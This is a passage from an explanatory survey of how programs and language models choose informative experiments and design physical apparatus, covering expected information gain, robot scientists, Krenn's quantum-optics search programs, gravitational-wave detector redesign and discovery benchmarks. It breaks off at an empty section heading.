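*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the game of 20 Questions. A player trying to identify a celebrity could ask "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" The answer is hard to predict, but even someone who knew the celebrity's identity would find it almost as hard. In the paper's made-up numbers, the question has 0.89 bits of unpredictability, of which 0.88 are noise. "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits, of which only 0.17 are noise, so it is a much better question.

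The same calculation applies to the early tests of Bell's theorem. With equal odds on quantum mechanics and the simple local model, the expected gain at 0 or 90 degrees is exactly zero, however many photon pairs the experimenter counts. At 22.5 degrees, each pair would yield an expected 0.012 bits or so with perfect equipment, which is very little but adds up over thousands of pairs. The calculation also applies to the three causal explanations of X and Y. If they are equally likely, passively recording one more pair of X and Y values has an expected gain of zero, while one trial of setting X to 1 has an expected gain of about 0.064 bits.

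Lindley's measure does not include cost. If test A costs 1 unit and test B costs 5, the first run of A yields 0.147 bits per unit and B yields only 0.106. Later runs of A yield less because they partly repeat what the earlier ones showed. Five runs of A therefore yield 0.527 bits in total, almost exactly what one run of B yields for the same cost. B would probably be quicker, but an experimenter using A could stop early if the first few results were convincing.

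### Why the calculation is expensive

With two hypotheses and two possible results, a person can do the calculation by hand. In a real problem, each hypothesis is usually an equation with several unknown constants, and the result is a number or a whole curve. To score one experiment, a program has to simulate many possible results and calculate how probable each one is by averaging over all the hypotheses and all plausible values of their constants.

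With 1,000 simulated results and 1,000 sets of constants, one score takes a million evaluations, and comparing 1,000 possible experiments takes a billion. Each evaluation may mean running a simulator. Each real result changes the probabilities, so the program then has to start again. Using fewer samples reduces the computation but makes the score noisier. It also biases the score, because errors in the inner average pass through a logarithm.

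Most programs save work by looking only one experiment ahead, and some score only a short menu of experiments. Another option is to train a neural network in advance on many simulated investigations, so that it can propose the next experiment quickly. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, uses a shortcut that avoids simulating results altogether. Each candidate model makes its average prediction for an experiment, and the program measures how far apart the predictions are:

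disagreement = sum over models of weight × (model's prediction − average prediction)² ÷ noise variance.

Each model's weight is its current probability. With noise left out, this gives 0.04 for test A, 0.16 for B and 0 for C, the same order as the full calculation. But the shortcut can mislead. A test between two hypotheses can yield at most 1 bit of information, while the disagreement between their predictions has no upper limit. And if two models predict the same average but a different spread of results, the shortcut treats them as identical.

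### Finding out what is true, or finding the best yield

A chemist who mainly wants to increase a reaction's yield would often use a different method, Bayesian optimisation. A program fits a statistical model to the yields measured so far. For every untried combination of settings, the model predicts a yield and a margin of uncertainty. The program then picks the most promising combination, for instance the one with the largest expected improvement on the best yield so far. Uncertainty counts in a combination's favour only because its yield might turn out to be excellent.

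Maximising a reaction's yield and learning its mechanism can require different experiments. Suppose two proposed mechanisms both predict a 70% yield at 80 °C, but at 40 °C one predicts 10% and the other 30%. Bayesian optimisation of the yield would not select a run at 40 °C, because the yield is poor under either mechanism. Someone who wants to know the mechanism should choose that run, because a run at 80 °C cannot distinguish the two.

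Both methods fit into a more general idea from decision theory, the value of information, which measures an experiment by how much it is expected to improve a later decision. Murphy shows that this value equals expected information gain when the decision is to assign probabilities to the models and those probabilities are scored with a logarithmic rule. If the decision is instead a forecast, there is no value in distinguishing two models that always make the same forecast. Whether a program deserves credit for a discovery therefore depends partly on which decision its experiments were chosen to improve. A self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiment for automated equipment, can find a better catalyst without learning much about why it works.

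### Adam

King's yeast robot, Adam, grew out of an early attempt to weigh information against cost in a real laboratory. King and colleagues described the first version in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). Its program had a logical model of how yeast makes certain amino acids, but the model didn't include which gene produces each enzyme involved.

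A yeast strain that lacks one of these genes cannot complete the chain of reactions, so it doesn't grow on a basic medium. It does grow if the medium contains a compound that the chain produces after the missing step. Each hypothesis matched a gene to an enzyme, and each experiment combined a strain with added compounds, some much more expensive than others. The program looked for the cheapest way to narrow the hypotheses to one. It added the price of each experiment to an entropy-based estimate of what the remaining experiments would cost.

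This strategy cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It was also competitive with people who attempted the same task. But the robot was rediscovering answers that biologists already knew.

The full-scale Adam, in *The Automation of Science* (2009), worked on questions that its database listed as open. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain reactions but had not identified the genes for the enzymes responsible. Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled the genes for those enzymes in other species, and compared the growth of strains lacking the candidate genes with that of normal yeast. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12, and King's team verified some of the conclusions by hand. But their literature search found strong existing evidence, missing from the database, for six of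 the hypotheses.

Adam considered only hypotheses of the form "gene X encodes enzyme Y". Choosing experiments by information and cost works well within such limits, but the calculation can be seriously misleading if the truth lies outside them.

### When the true explanation is missing

Suppose a program repeats test B to decide between its two hypotheses, but a third hypothesis that nobody has listed is true. Under this third hypothesis, test B is positive half the time. Each positive result multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by nine, and each negative result divides them by nine. After 20 runs, there is about an 82% chance that the results are not split exactly ten to ten, in which case the program will assign more than 98% probability to one of the two false hypotheses. The expected information gain of any further test is then close to zero, so the calculation gives no reason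 to continue.

The formula contains no check for the error. An experimenter who looked at the results would notice it at once, because one hypothesis predicts about 18 positive results out of 20 and the other predicts about 2, but the actual number would be near 10.

In an open hypothesis space, the true explanation may not be among those under consideration. Bayes' rule only moves probability between the listed hypotheses. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting more data will not add a missing one.

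A bad list of hypotheses also leads to bad experiments. *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which random experiments did better than ones a program had selected. A program with the wrong models keeps testing the narrow region where those models disagree, but the evidence against all of them may lie elsewhere. Random experiments are wasteful, but they sometimes find that evidence.

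### Model Discovery Agent

Murphy's program, the Model Discovery Agent (MDA), checks for this problem and tries to fix it. A language model writes candidate models, and ordinary numerical routines do everything else, including fitting and weighting those models and choosing the experiments.

The enzyme test shows how the steps fit together. It has 57 simulated reactions, and the task is to find an equation for a reaction's speed. The equation can depend on seven quantities: four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. MDA starts with three measurements, nine standard rate laws and up to 12 other laws that the language model writes.

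MDA first fits the constants in each law and gives the law a weight, which is higher for a better fit and lower for each extra constant. With 15 measurements, adding a constant that doesn't improve the fit cuts a law's weight by a factor of about four.

It then searches all seven quantities for the conditions under which the weighted laws' predictions differ most. The simulator returns the reaction speed under those conditions, with 1% noise, and MDA refits every law.

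MDA then checks how well the best law fits by calculating the median relative error between its predictions and the measurements. If the error is too large, the language model receives the data and the current laws' errors, and writes six new laws. MDA fits and weights these too, and keeps at most 24 laws. If a single law has more than 90% of the weight and fits well, MDA cuts the pool to six laws. Then it chooses another experiment.

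In one run, the fit was poor enough to bring in new laws after 6 measurements and again after 15. A law from the second batch sharply reduced the error. But the check can be slow to react. Because it relies on a median, a single surprising measurement may not trigger it, and sometimes that measurement is the only warning. MDA may also discard a law that later data would have favoured.

After 25 measurements, MDA had found a sufficiently accurate law in 78% of runs, compared with 16% for LLM-AutoSciLab, the system that came with the benchmark. LLM-AutoSciLab combines a language model with symbolic regression, an automated search for equations that fit the data. The gap probably overstates MDA's advantage in ordinary use, because LLM-AutoSciLab's makers had tested it with more measurements, and Murphy switched off some of its intermediate fitting.

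Murphy's comparisons between versions of MDA further show where the improvement comes from. After 15 measurements, the full version's success rate was 33 percentage points higher than that of a version limited to the nine standard laws, and its squared error was about one-seventeenth as large. Both versions always succeeded on the nine reactions that followed a standard law, so the language model's proposals raised the success rate only on reactions whose law was not among those nine.

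To measure how much choosing experiments helped, Murphy replaced MDA's choices with random ones on 12 of the reactions. After 15 measurements, the squared error with MDA's choices was about a third of the error with random ones. The two comparisons used different sets of reactions, but they suggest that having the right law on the list mattered more than picking the best measurement.

Calculating which experiment to run doesn't always help. In a separate test, MDA had to find out how many hidden sources were producing a signal, and its choices did no better than random ones. When Murphy tried a score that also rewarded determining the models' constants, including the positions of the sources, MDA clustered its measurements next to one suspected source and did worse than random. Yuh and colleagues, whose system is otherwise similar, report that scoring models and constants together worked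 better than scoring either alone. The difference may be because their program estimates the expected information gain directly, while MDA uses the disagreement shortcut.

### Experiments chosen by a language model

Murphy tested whether the language model could choose the experiments itself. GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that wrote the candidate laws, had to predict the speeds of the simulated reactions directly from a list of measurements, without writing an equation. In one version the measurements came from experiments that MDA had chosen, and in the other they came from experiments that the language model chose.

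The language model predicted slightly better from its own experiments than from MDA's. Murphy's explanation is that experiments that tell equations apart are not necessarily the best examples for a language model to generalise from. With either set of experiments, its predictions were much less accurate than MDA's. The comparison didn't include MDA fitting its equations to the experiments that the language model chose, so it doesn't show which experiments were better for finding the law.

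### Glucose and neurons

Unlike the enzyme task, Murphy's second test involves hidden variables that change over time. It uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients, each with 13 hidden quantities such as the insulin in different parts of the body. MDA received only noisy readings of glucose and insulin over six hours. It started with two recorded sessions per patient and chose four more from a menu of 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses.

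MDA then predicted how the same patient would respond to 12 new combinations, given the first 45 minutes of readings. It predicted glucose much more accurately than the language model or two standard statistical methods, but only matched the statistical methods on insulin, which is easier to predict. After one patient's third session, the language model proposed adding two hidden variables, one for a delay in insulin's action and one for a lag in the sensor. MDA selected the model with these variables over the simpler ones. Both statistical methods used the sessions that MDA had chosen, so their results provide little evidence about whether it chose well.

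The third test uses six simulated neurons. Each has the standard machinery for producing electrical spikes plus one extra mechanism, and in five of them that mechanism is not a textbook one. MDA started with two weak electrical pulses, which were unlikely to reveal the extra mechanism, and chose eight more experiments from 90 pulse patterns. Its score depended on how well it predicted features such as spike count under 24 new patterns.

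Real ion channels open and close at random, and so do the simulated ones. The main finding is that versions of MDA whose models included this randomness had much smaller errors than versions that treated the neuron as deterministic, though both were more accurate than the language model's direct predictions. In a simpler comparison of two mechanisms, ignoring the randomness led to confident support for the wrong one. So a list of hypotheses can include the right mechanism and still mislead if every hypothesis on it gets the randomness wrong.

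These tests don't show how much of the success comes from recall. The language model's input identified the subject as enzymes, patients or neurons, and many of the harder reactions combine familiar pieces of chemistry. Yuh and colleagues tried to reduce this advantage by hiding the variable names and task descriptions in three of their four sets of simulated problems. Their system still had lower final errors than the competing language-model systems, including LLM-AutoSciLab, so recognising the subject can't fully explain the results.

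### Neural networks as hypotheses

ATLAS, from Éltető and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tries to discover how a simulated learner makes decisions, without using a language model. Its hypotheses are small neural networks, trained to use as few internal variables as possible so that people can understand how they work. The learner repeatedly chooses between options that may or may not give a reward, and an experiment is a table that fixes which options would give a reward in each round.

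ATLAS starts with a random table and flips one entry at a time. It keeps a flip if the networks' behaviour becomes easier to tell apart, and stops when no flip helps. It does this from 128 random starting tables and runs the best result.

The program's tables don't look like the ones psychologists usually design. When the researchers asked for a table to separate a slow learner from a faster one, the program produced long blocks in which one or both options gave rewards, with a single reward missing in the middle of a block. It omitted that reward in the same round in all ten repetitions. The omission makes the faster learner change its behaviour abruptly, while the slow one barely reacts.

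For both types of learner in the study, ATLAS recovered the correct structure in all eight runs within 100 experiments. Random tables needed 1,000 experiments to do as well. A standard design by human experts also needed 1,000 for one type of learner, and never did as well for the other. However, earlier work had shown that these networks could represent both learners, so the study doesn't test what happens when the networks can't represent the learner. It also involved no people or animals.

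With two options and 50 rounds, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables, or about 10³⁰. But ATLAS is only choosing settings, and it can't decide to measure reaction times or change the game. MDA also chooses settings when it picks a temperature and a set of concentrations. With the glucose and neuron simulators, it chooses from listed experiments. Both programs can add hypotheses as they go, but people fixed the design space in advance.

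### Letting a language model write the experiments too

BED-LLM, Choudhury and colleagues' system for 20 Questions, is more flexible. A language model lists things the answer might be, and the program removes any that contradict earlier replies. The language model then writes several possible questions and estimates how likely each reply would be for each item left on the list. The program uses these estimates to calculate the expected information gain of each question, and it asks the one with the highest.

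With this method, GPT-4o identified 93 out of 100 animals, compared with 45 when it simply made up its own questions. Choudhury and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version, using GPT-4o | Animals identified | Celebrities identified |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 86% |
| Picks the question with the least predictable reply | 88% | 64% |
| Language model picks from the same kind of candidate questions | 70% | 50% |
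| Relies on the language model to remember earlier replies | 25% | 52% |

The second row corresponds to the mistake of choosing test C, which hurt results for celebrities. For animals, keeping track of what the replies had ruled out mattered even more than the choice of question. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may need less help with either task.

Writing questions and then scoring them would be an attractive way to design laboratory experiments, since the language model could propose tests that nobody had listed in advance. But laboratory tests are harder to score than questions about celebrities. Anyone who knows who a celebrity is can usually say whether that person is European, so the language model's estimates are good enough. To score a new laboratory test, the program needs the probability of each result under each hypothesis, and for an untried apparatus it must also account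 for the ways the apparatus might fail. In 1956, a program could have used Lee and Yang's equations to work out what to count, but not to predict that Wu's crystal housing would collapse.

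## Can a search program invent apparatus that physicists had not thought of?

Optics is one of the few fields where a program can predict fairly well what an untried apparatus will do, because crystals, mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam in two) obey well-known equations. For about ten years, physicists have used simulators based on these equations to search for new arrangements. A person specifies what the apparatus should achieve, such as a particular quantum state or a certain sensitivity, and the program looks for a layout that achieves it. The program doesn't compare hypotheses or calculate expected information gain.

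### From a parts list to a layout

In a small example from quantum optics, the goal is to produce a quantum state of four photons, each of which can be in one of two modes, 0 or 1, such as two directions of polarisation. The photons should be in a superposition of 0000 and 1111, so that measuring them always gives the same mode for all four. Physicists call this a GHZ state after Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger, who described it in 1989.

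A person first has to list the parts the program can use. In this case, the parts are crystals that convert laser light into pairs of photons, and four paths, a, b, c and d, each ending at a detector. A crystal can send its two photons down any two of the paths, in any combination of modes. The experimenter counts only the events in which all four detectors register a photon.

The program then needs a way to write down every possible arrangement. In Krenn's notation, each path is a dot and each photon pair is a line joining two dots, so the apparatus becomes a graph. A line's colour shows the photons' modes, and its weight is the amplitude for producing that pair, a number whose square gives a probability. Six pairs of paths and four combinations of modes make 24 possible lines. Any arrangement of these crystals is therefore a list of 24 weights, where a weight of zero means the crystal is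 absent.

To simulate an arrangement, the program looks for two crystals that would together send one photon down each path. The paths can pair up in three ways: a–b with c–d, a–c with b–d, or a–d with b–c. If the detectors cannot reveal which crystals fired, quantum mechanics adds the amplitudes of the three possibilities. For the result 0000, the total is

A(0000) = w(ab) · w(cd) + w(ac) · w(bd) + w(ad) · w(bc),

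where each w is the weight of a crystal that emits both photons in mode 0. The other 15 possible results have similar formulas.

The score is the fidelity, which measures how close the output is to the goal. If all the weights are real numbers, it is

F = [A(0000) + A(1111)]² ÷ (2 × the sum of all 16 squared amplitudes).

A perfect GHZ state scores 1. Three layouts show how the score behaves:

| Layout | Results when all four detectors click | Fidelity |
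|---|---|---|
| All 24 lines, with equal weights | All 16, equally often | 0.125 |
| Two separate entangled pairs, one on a–b and one on c–d | 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111 | 0.5 |
| Four crystals: a–b and c–d in mode 0, a–c and b–d in mode 1 | 0000 and 1111 | 1 |

A physicist might try the second layout first, since it uses two ordinary sources of entangled photons. But the two pairs are not correlated with each other, so half the results are wrong.

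The program usually starts from random weights. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the fidelity, moves all the weights in the direction that improves it, and repeats. The search can get stuck at a mediocre layout that no small change improves, so programs often start from many points. Once the fidelity is high enough, the program prunes the graph by deleting unnecessary lines. In the four-crystal layout, deleting any line would lower the fidelity to 0.5, so the pruning stops.

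### Melvin and the result that looked like a bug

Krenn's first program, Melvin, used a cruder search. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes how Melvin placed components at random along six light paths, calculated the resulting state with symbolic algebra, and checked it against the user's criteria. If the state passed, the program removed any unnecessary components and reported the design.

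Krenn's group had been unable to design an experiment for a GHZ state of three photons with three modes each, a superposition of 000, 111 and 222. The modes were different amounts of twist in the light wave. The available parts could be arranged in about 10¹⁵ ways. In 150 hours on a laptop, Melvin found 51 designs for states with different kinds of entanglement, including the first feasible design for the three-mode GHZ state.

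That design starts with two crystals, each of which can emit a pair of photons in three ways, giving nine combinations. A component that sorts photons by whether their twist is even or odd removes the four combinations in which one pair is even and the other is odd, leaving five. A beam splitter then merges two of the paths, which erases the information about which crystal a photon came from. One photon serves as a trigger, and detecting it leaves the other three in the desired state.

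The three photons play the same role in the state but different roles in the layout. Quanta Magazine reports that Zeilinger, who was Krenn's adviser, thought this explained why the group had missed the layout, because they had been biased in some way. Of the 51 designs, 50 left one path unmixed with the others, which was useful because it excluded events in which both pairs came from the same crystal.

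Melvin could also add successful arrangements to its own parts list. This sped up a separate search for devices that move a photon through a repeating cycle of modes. Using only the original parts, Melvin found no three-step or eight-step cycle in 250 hours. With the additions, it found a three-step cycle in 90 minutes on average and an eight-step cycle in three and a half hours. But it could not add a component that Krenn had left out. Some designs required a dimmer beam, and since the list had no filters, Melvin used beam splitters to discard half the light.

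Krenn got the GHZ design overnight, but the experiment took another four years to work. With the parity test, too, getting the apparatus to work took much longer than coming up with the idea.

A different result confused Krenn in early 2016. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* recounts that he had given Melvin two crystals, each able to produce a pair entangled in three dimensions, and expected at most nine dimensions from combining them. When one design produced more, he first thought the program had a bug.

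Melvin's design was correct. It placed the crystals inside an interferometer, which splits light between paths and recombines it, and this made two crystals behave like a larger number with overlapping paths. A group at the University of Rochester had introduced the underlying technique in 1991, and Zeilinger and colleagues had found another version in 1994. Suppose two crystals each emit 1,000 photon pairs a second into the same paths. If their amplitudes are in step, the total amplitude doubles and the rate quadruples to 4,000 pairs a second, but if they are out of step, they cancel and no pairs emerge.

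Once Krenn and his colleagues understood the design, they generalised it to more crystals. In the four-crystal graph, for example, if all four crystals emitted in mode 0, both ways of supplying the four paths would give 0000, and their amplitudes would add or cancel. Lan-Tian Feng's team at the University of Science and Technology of China, working with Krenn, built such an experiment on a photonic chip and collected data for more than 16 hours. Components on an optical table would probably have drifted too much in that time.

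### Designs that people can understand

The first designs often took Krenn's group days or weeks to understand. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) explain how this led them to the philosopher Henk de Regt. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without calculating them exactly. For example, someone who understands the four-crystal layout can see, without working out all 16 amplitudes, that it produces only 0000 and 1111.

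Krenn's group built this idea into a program called Theseus, which was also much faster than Melvin. Theseus represents the apparatus as a graph and prunes it until removing anything more would destroy the result. Krenn and Champion report that one of its solutions, for producing entangled two-mode photons together with a signal that the photons are ready, was structured clearly enough that they could extend it to more modes by hand. This is good evidence of understanding in de Regt's sense, because they applied the idea to a problem the program hadn't solved.

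Pruning doesn't guarantee that people will understand a design, though, because a layout with few parts may still work in an unfamiliar way. De Regt's definition is also hard to turn into a score that a program could maximise. Krenn and Champion instead test whether a system can teach what it has found, but they concede that this doesn't scale.

*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) describes their next program, which extended the method to many kinds of problem. PyTheus's best-known result concerns entanglement swapping. In 1993 Zeilinger and colleagues proposed starting with two entangled pairs, A–B and C–D, and measuring B and C together. This destroys B and C but leaves A and D entangled, although they have never interacted.

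Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Sören Arlt, a student of Krenn's, used PyTheus to search for the best way to do this. The resulting layout was simpler than Zeilinger's, looked nothing like it, and borrowed from multiphoton interference, a separate area of research. Krenn was convinced it was wrong, but the group then did a separate mathematical analysis, which showed that it would work. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and confirmed that it did.

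### Redesigning gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, which first detected gravitational waves in 2015, works like Michelson and Morley's apparatus but is much larger. Laser light travels up and down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, and a passing wave changes the difference between their lengths by less than the width of a proton. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who had led a team improving the detectors, wanted to know whether Krenn's approach could find a better layout.

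There are too many possible layouts to try them all. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) counts 3,000 with one laser, two detectors and four mirrors or beam splitters, and more than 100 million with ten such elements. These counts don't include the choice of the mirrors' reflectivities and the distances between them.

Their solution was a very general layout, a square grid in which each cell has a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors of adjustable transparency. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program can turn one layout into another by changing numbers gradually. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. With suitable values, the grid can reproduce the design for Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors.

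A standard simulator called Finesse calculated each layout's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer frequencies, the search often produced what they call pathological solutions, presumably layouts that did well at the tested frequencies and badly in between. The score also penalised layouts that sent too much laser power through a component. The search program, Urania, ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel from a shared pool of designs, while a separate process simplified the designs. Scores barely changed for long periods, then jumped when Urania found a new strategy. The whole search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

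Voyager's settings were not chosen for each of the frequency ranges in the study. For a fair comparison, the researchers reoptimised more than 50 of these settings for each range, so that any remaining advantage had to come from the layout. They found about 50 layouts that outperformed the reoptimised Voyager. The best one for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could therefore detect events about 4.1 times as far away, in nearly 69 times the volume of space, which is why the paper estimates up to 69 times as many observable events.

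These figures include quantum noise and laser noise but not thermal noise, one of Voyager's main limits, which an appendix analyzes separately. The gain in a real detector could therefore be smaller. However, most of the designs would not require extreme changes to the existing LIGO sites. Many replace LIGO's single laser with two weaker ones that feed the arms from their far ends. The best design for a broad range of frequencies uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager would use one 152-watt laser.

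Adhikari told Quanta Magazine about another trick, which took the team months to understand. The program had added a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector, where light circulated before being measured. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known about this idea. By the same reasoning about volume, it would have made roughly a third to a half more detections. His estimate is much lower than the paper's best figures, but those are for a future detector at selected frequencies.

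The detector paper appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025, and its designs exist only in simulation.

### One program for a family of experiments

A search program such as PyTheus normally finds one layout for one target. To get the same state with more photons, a physicist has to start the search again, and it soon becomes too large. Arlt, Krenn and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a language model to write a short Python program that generates the layout for every size. They published this method, which they call meta-design, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

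The four-photon GHZ state illustrates such a general rule. The crystals that produce it form a ring, a–b, b–d, d–c and c–a, and alternate between mode 0 and mode 1. Six crystals in an alternating ring produce a six-photon GHZ state, and eight produce an eight-photon one, because there are always exactly two ways to supply each path with one photon. A few lines of code can express this rule, and a reader can see from them why it works. This readability was one of the aims, according to the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026).

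Gragera Garcés reports that the researchers tried 20 families of quantum states, some of which had no known rule, and that the language model produced a valid rule for six of them. Four of the six already had known solutions, and the rules for the other two were new. The model is small, with about 100 million parameters, and it doesn't check its own answers, so the researchers had to simulate each layout and calculate its fidelity. As of April 2026, nobody had built the new designs.

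Anubuddhi, a system of several language-model agents, has the more modest aim of letting physicists request an experiment in one sentence, without learning to use graphs (Rithvik, 2025). The system chooses from a library of more than 50 basic components and from arrangements that users have approved, then writes a simulation to check its design. Rithvik tested it on 13 experiments. The simulations matched the structure of the intended experiments well, but Rithvik warns that their numerical predictions need expert review. All 13 experiments were already well known, so the tests give little evidence of whether the system can invent new ones. A related system from Krenn's group, AI-Mandel, proposes quantum experiments of its own.

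### Particle detectors

*Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), a statement of the field's ambitions, suggests that AI could lead physicists to unexpected designs for future facilities, which aren't constrained by existing hardware. GRACE (Hill and Ryoo, 2026), an agent that designs particle detectors, is an early attempt. Its language model reads a request or a published paper, builds a simplified simulation of the detector, and then tries modifications.

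One task was to design a calorimeter, which absorbs a particle to measure its energy. GRACE compared three crystal materials, chose lead tungstate, and then found that arranging it in towers pointing at the source worked better than a single block. Hill and Ryoo observe that CMS, a large experiment at CERN, uses the same material and geometry, but the prompt had already told GRACE this. They report an average improvement of 38.7% over the block, but their figures for the three energies tested imply about 28%, and at the highest energy the towers did worse.

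In a second task, GRACE designed a detector that uses iron to stop pions while letting muons through. It found that making the iron 50% thicker improved pion rejection by a factor of 7.4 but made the muon measurement less precise, a trade-off detector designers know well. A cylindrical version gave a strangely high value for the pions. GRACE recorded this as an anomaly but did not investigate whether the cause was physical or a mistake in the simulation, which an experimenter would want to know before choosing between the designs.

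For a third task, GRACE worked from a paper on DarkSide-50, a dark-matter detector, without the paper's measured performance. Leaving out the measurements was meant to prevent hindsight, but a language model trained on later physics may know the results anyway. GRACE is also limited to three basic detector shapes. So far, it has shown that an agent can set up and compare detector simulations, which is useful, but it has not produced a layout that would surprise a detector physicist.

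### What physicists have built

*Nature* published a survey of the whole approach, *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence*, on 2 September 2026. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, the researchers conclude that AI can propose experiments in several areas of physics that give more precise results than human designs do. Krenn's own list includes microscopes and telescopes as well as gravitational-wave detectors. But the designs have reached very different stages:

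| Design | Where it came from | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Three-photon GHZ state with three modes | Melvin | Laboratory, about four years later |
| Interference between four crystals | Physicists generalising a Melvin design | Laboratory, on a photonic chip |
| Simpler entanglement swapping | PyTheus | Laboratory, in Nanjing in 2024 |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Urania | Simulation |
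| Two new rules for families of quantum states | Meta-design | Simulation |
| Calorimeter and muon detector | GRACE | Simulation |

*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) refers to several more of Melvin's designs that physicists have built. All the laboratory successes here are in quantum optics, where testing a new layout may need only a table of standard parts. A four-kilometre detector costs far more to try out. There is therefore good evidence that these searches produce working apparatus for small optical experiments, but none yet for large detectors.

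### Search or invention?

Physicists disagree about how much credit the programs deserve. Robert Fickler, who worked on Melvin's GHZ experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the program mostly contributed speed and that the group could have found the design too, though he admitted they hadn't. His claim that they could have found it is impossible to check. The group's months of failure are evidence against it, but only four people were trying, and they may have shared a preference for symmetrical layouts.

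LIGO is a stronger case for the programs because many more people had worked on it. Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum physicist at the University of Toronto, argues that thousands of people had thought hard about LIGO for 40 years, so anything new that the program finds is something they all missed. Yet the ring appears to rely on principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier to reduce quantum noise, but that nobody had pursued experimentally. The LIGO physicists may have missed the idea, or had little reason to risk an untested layout on such an expensive machine. Either way, the program turned a neglected theory into a specific design with a calculated benefit.

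The other famous results also used a known physical principle in a new arrangement. Melvin's puzzling design used a technique from the early 1990s, and PyTheus's approach to entanglement swapping came from another branch of optics. Eric Cavalcanti, a physicist at Griffith University, told Scientific American in 2021 that such algorithms were still far from having truly new ideas.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) take a more generous view in *AI Finds A Way*, arguing that programs that learn by trial and error can create knowledge that no human had. Their examples include the Go program AlphaGo, which won a game in 2016 helped by a move that broke the conventions of expert play. The move was new to experts even though the rules of Go were completely known. By that standard, a new optical layout is also a discovery, even if every part obeys familiar equations.

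An apparatus can be a new invention even if its parts and principles are already known, as the cloud chamber was. But Melvin's search included no step like deciding to treat droplets as a record of a particle's path. The program found a state with unusually high entanglement, and Krenn and his colleagues then recognised that overlapping crystals could produce a new form of interference worth testing. The search seems to have made this discovery possible, since Steinberg doubts that people would have reached the generalisation without the program's design.

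People also chose the goal, listed the parts, wrote the simulator and worked out why the winning layouts did well. Meta-design shifts some of this work but doesn't remove it. Arlt told Gragera Garcés that researchers now think less about how to put components together and more about what space of arrangements the computer should explore. If they define that space badly, they may exclude the best experiment before the search begins.

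### Effects that the simulator leaves out

Every score in these searches comes from a simulator, so a design's score is only as reliable as the simulator. Searching for the highest score can make the effect of simulator errors worse, because it favours layouts whose performance the simulator overestimates. In one mild case, the simulator tested too few frequencies and the search produced pathological detector designs, a problem the researchers noticed and fixed. Other omissions are harder to notice, such as those in GRACE's calorimeter simulation, which left out radiation damage and realistic noise from the light sensors.

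Leaving physics out of a simulator is a deeper problem than leaving out noise. Suppose physicists had written a simulator of beta decay at the start of 1956. They believed in parity conservation, so they would have used equations that stay the same under mirror reflection. The simulator would then have predicted equal numbers of electrons along the nuclear spin and against it for every arrangement of cobalt, magnets and counters. A search for the layout with the largest difference would have scored every layout zero, including Wu's.

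The search would have become useful once a programmer had added Lee and Yang's parity-violating interaction to the simulator. But it could not have led physicists to doubt parity conservation in the first place, because it could find parity violation only if the simulator's equations already allowed it.

An apparatus designed with known physics may still detect something unknown. Adhikari wanted LIGO to cover a wider range of frequencies partly because he hoped to find "the wild new astrophysical thing no one has imagined". He could include the wider range in the score, but there is no formula for the chance of detecting an unimagined object, so Urania could not use that chance to choose between two detectors with the same calculated sensitivity.

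## Do language models choose informative experiments when the answer is hidden?

Urania and PyTheus could design apparatus only using physics that people had already written into a simulator. A language model can suggest an experiment from a plain description of a problem, but its suggestions are harder to judge. If researchers ask it to find out how gravity weakens with distance, it can answer from memory, regardless of what its experiments show.

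To prevent models from relying on laws they learned in training, researchers test them in simulated worlds with invented laws. For example, if gravity weakens in an unfamiliar way, the law a model learned is wrong in that world, and the model has to experiment to find the right one.

NewtonBench and BoxingGym, both from 2025, were early tests of this kind. NewtonBench alters known laws in 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. For example, an agent might choose two masses and the distance between them, receive the resulting force, and use such results to work out the altered law of gravitation. The best models of the time solved about 30% of the complex tasks, and a little measurement noise halved their performance. BoxingGym scores experiments by their expected information gain, and GPT-4o did poorly on it. Results on NewtonBench still depend heavily on difficulty. *Steering Automated Scientific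 Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muse-Glimmer-30B, a fairly small model, solved 94% of the easiest tasks but only 12.5% of the hardest.

In NewtonBench, the agent knows from the start which quantities matter, but an experimenter in an unfamiliar field usually doesn't. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes finding those quantities part of the task.

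### A session in DiscoverPhysics

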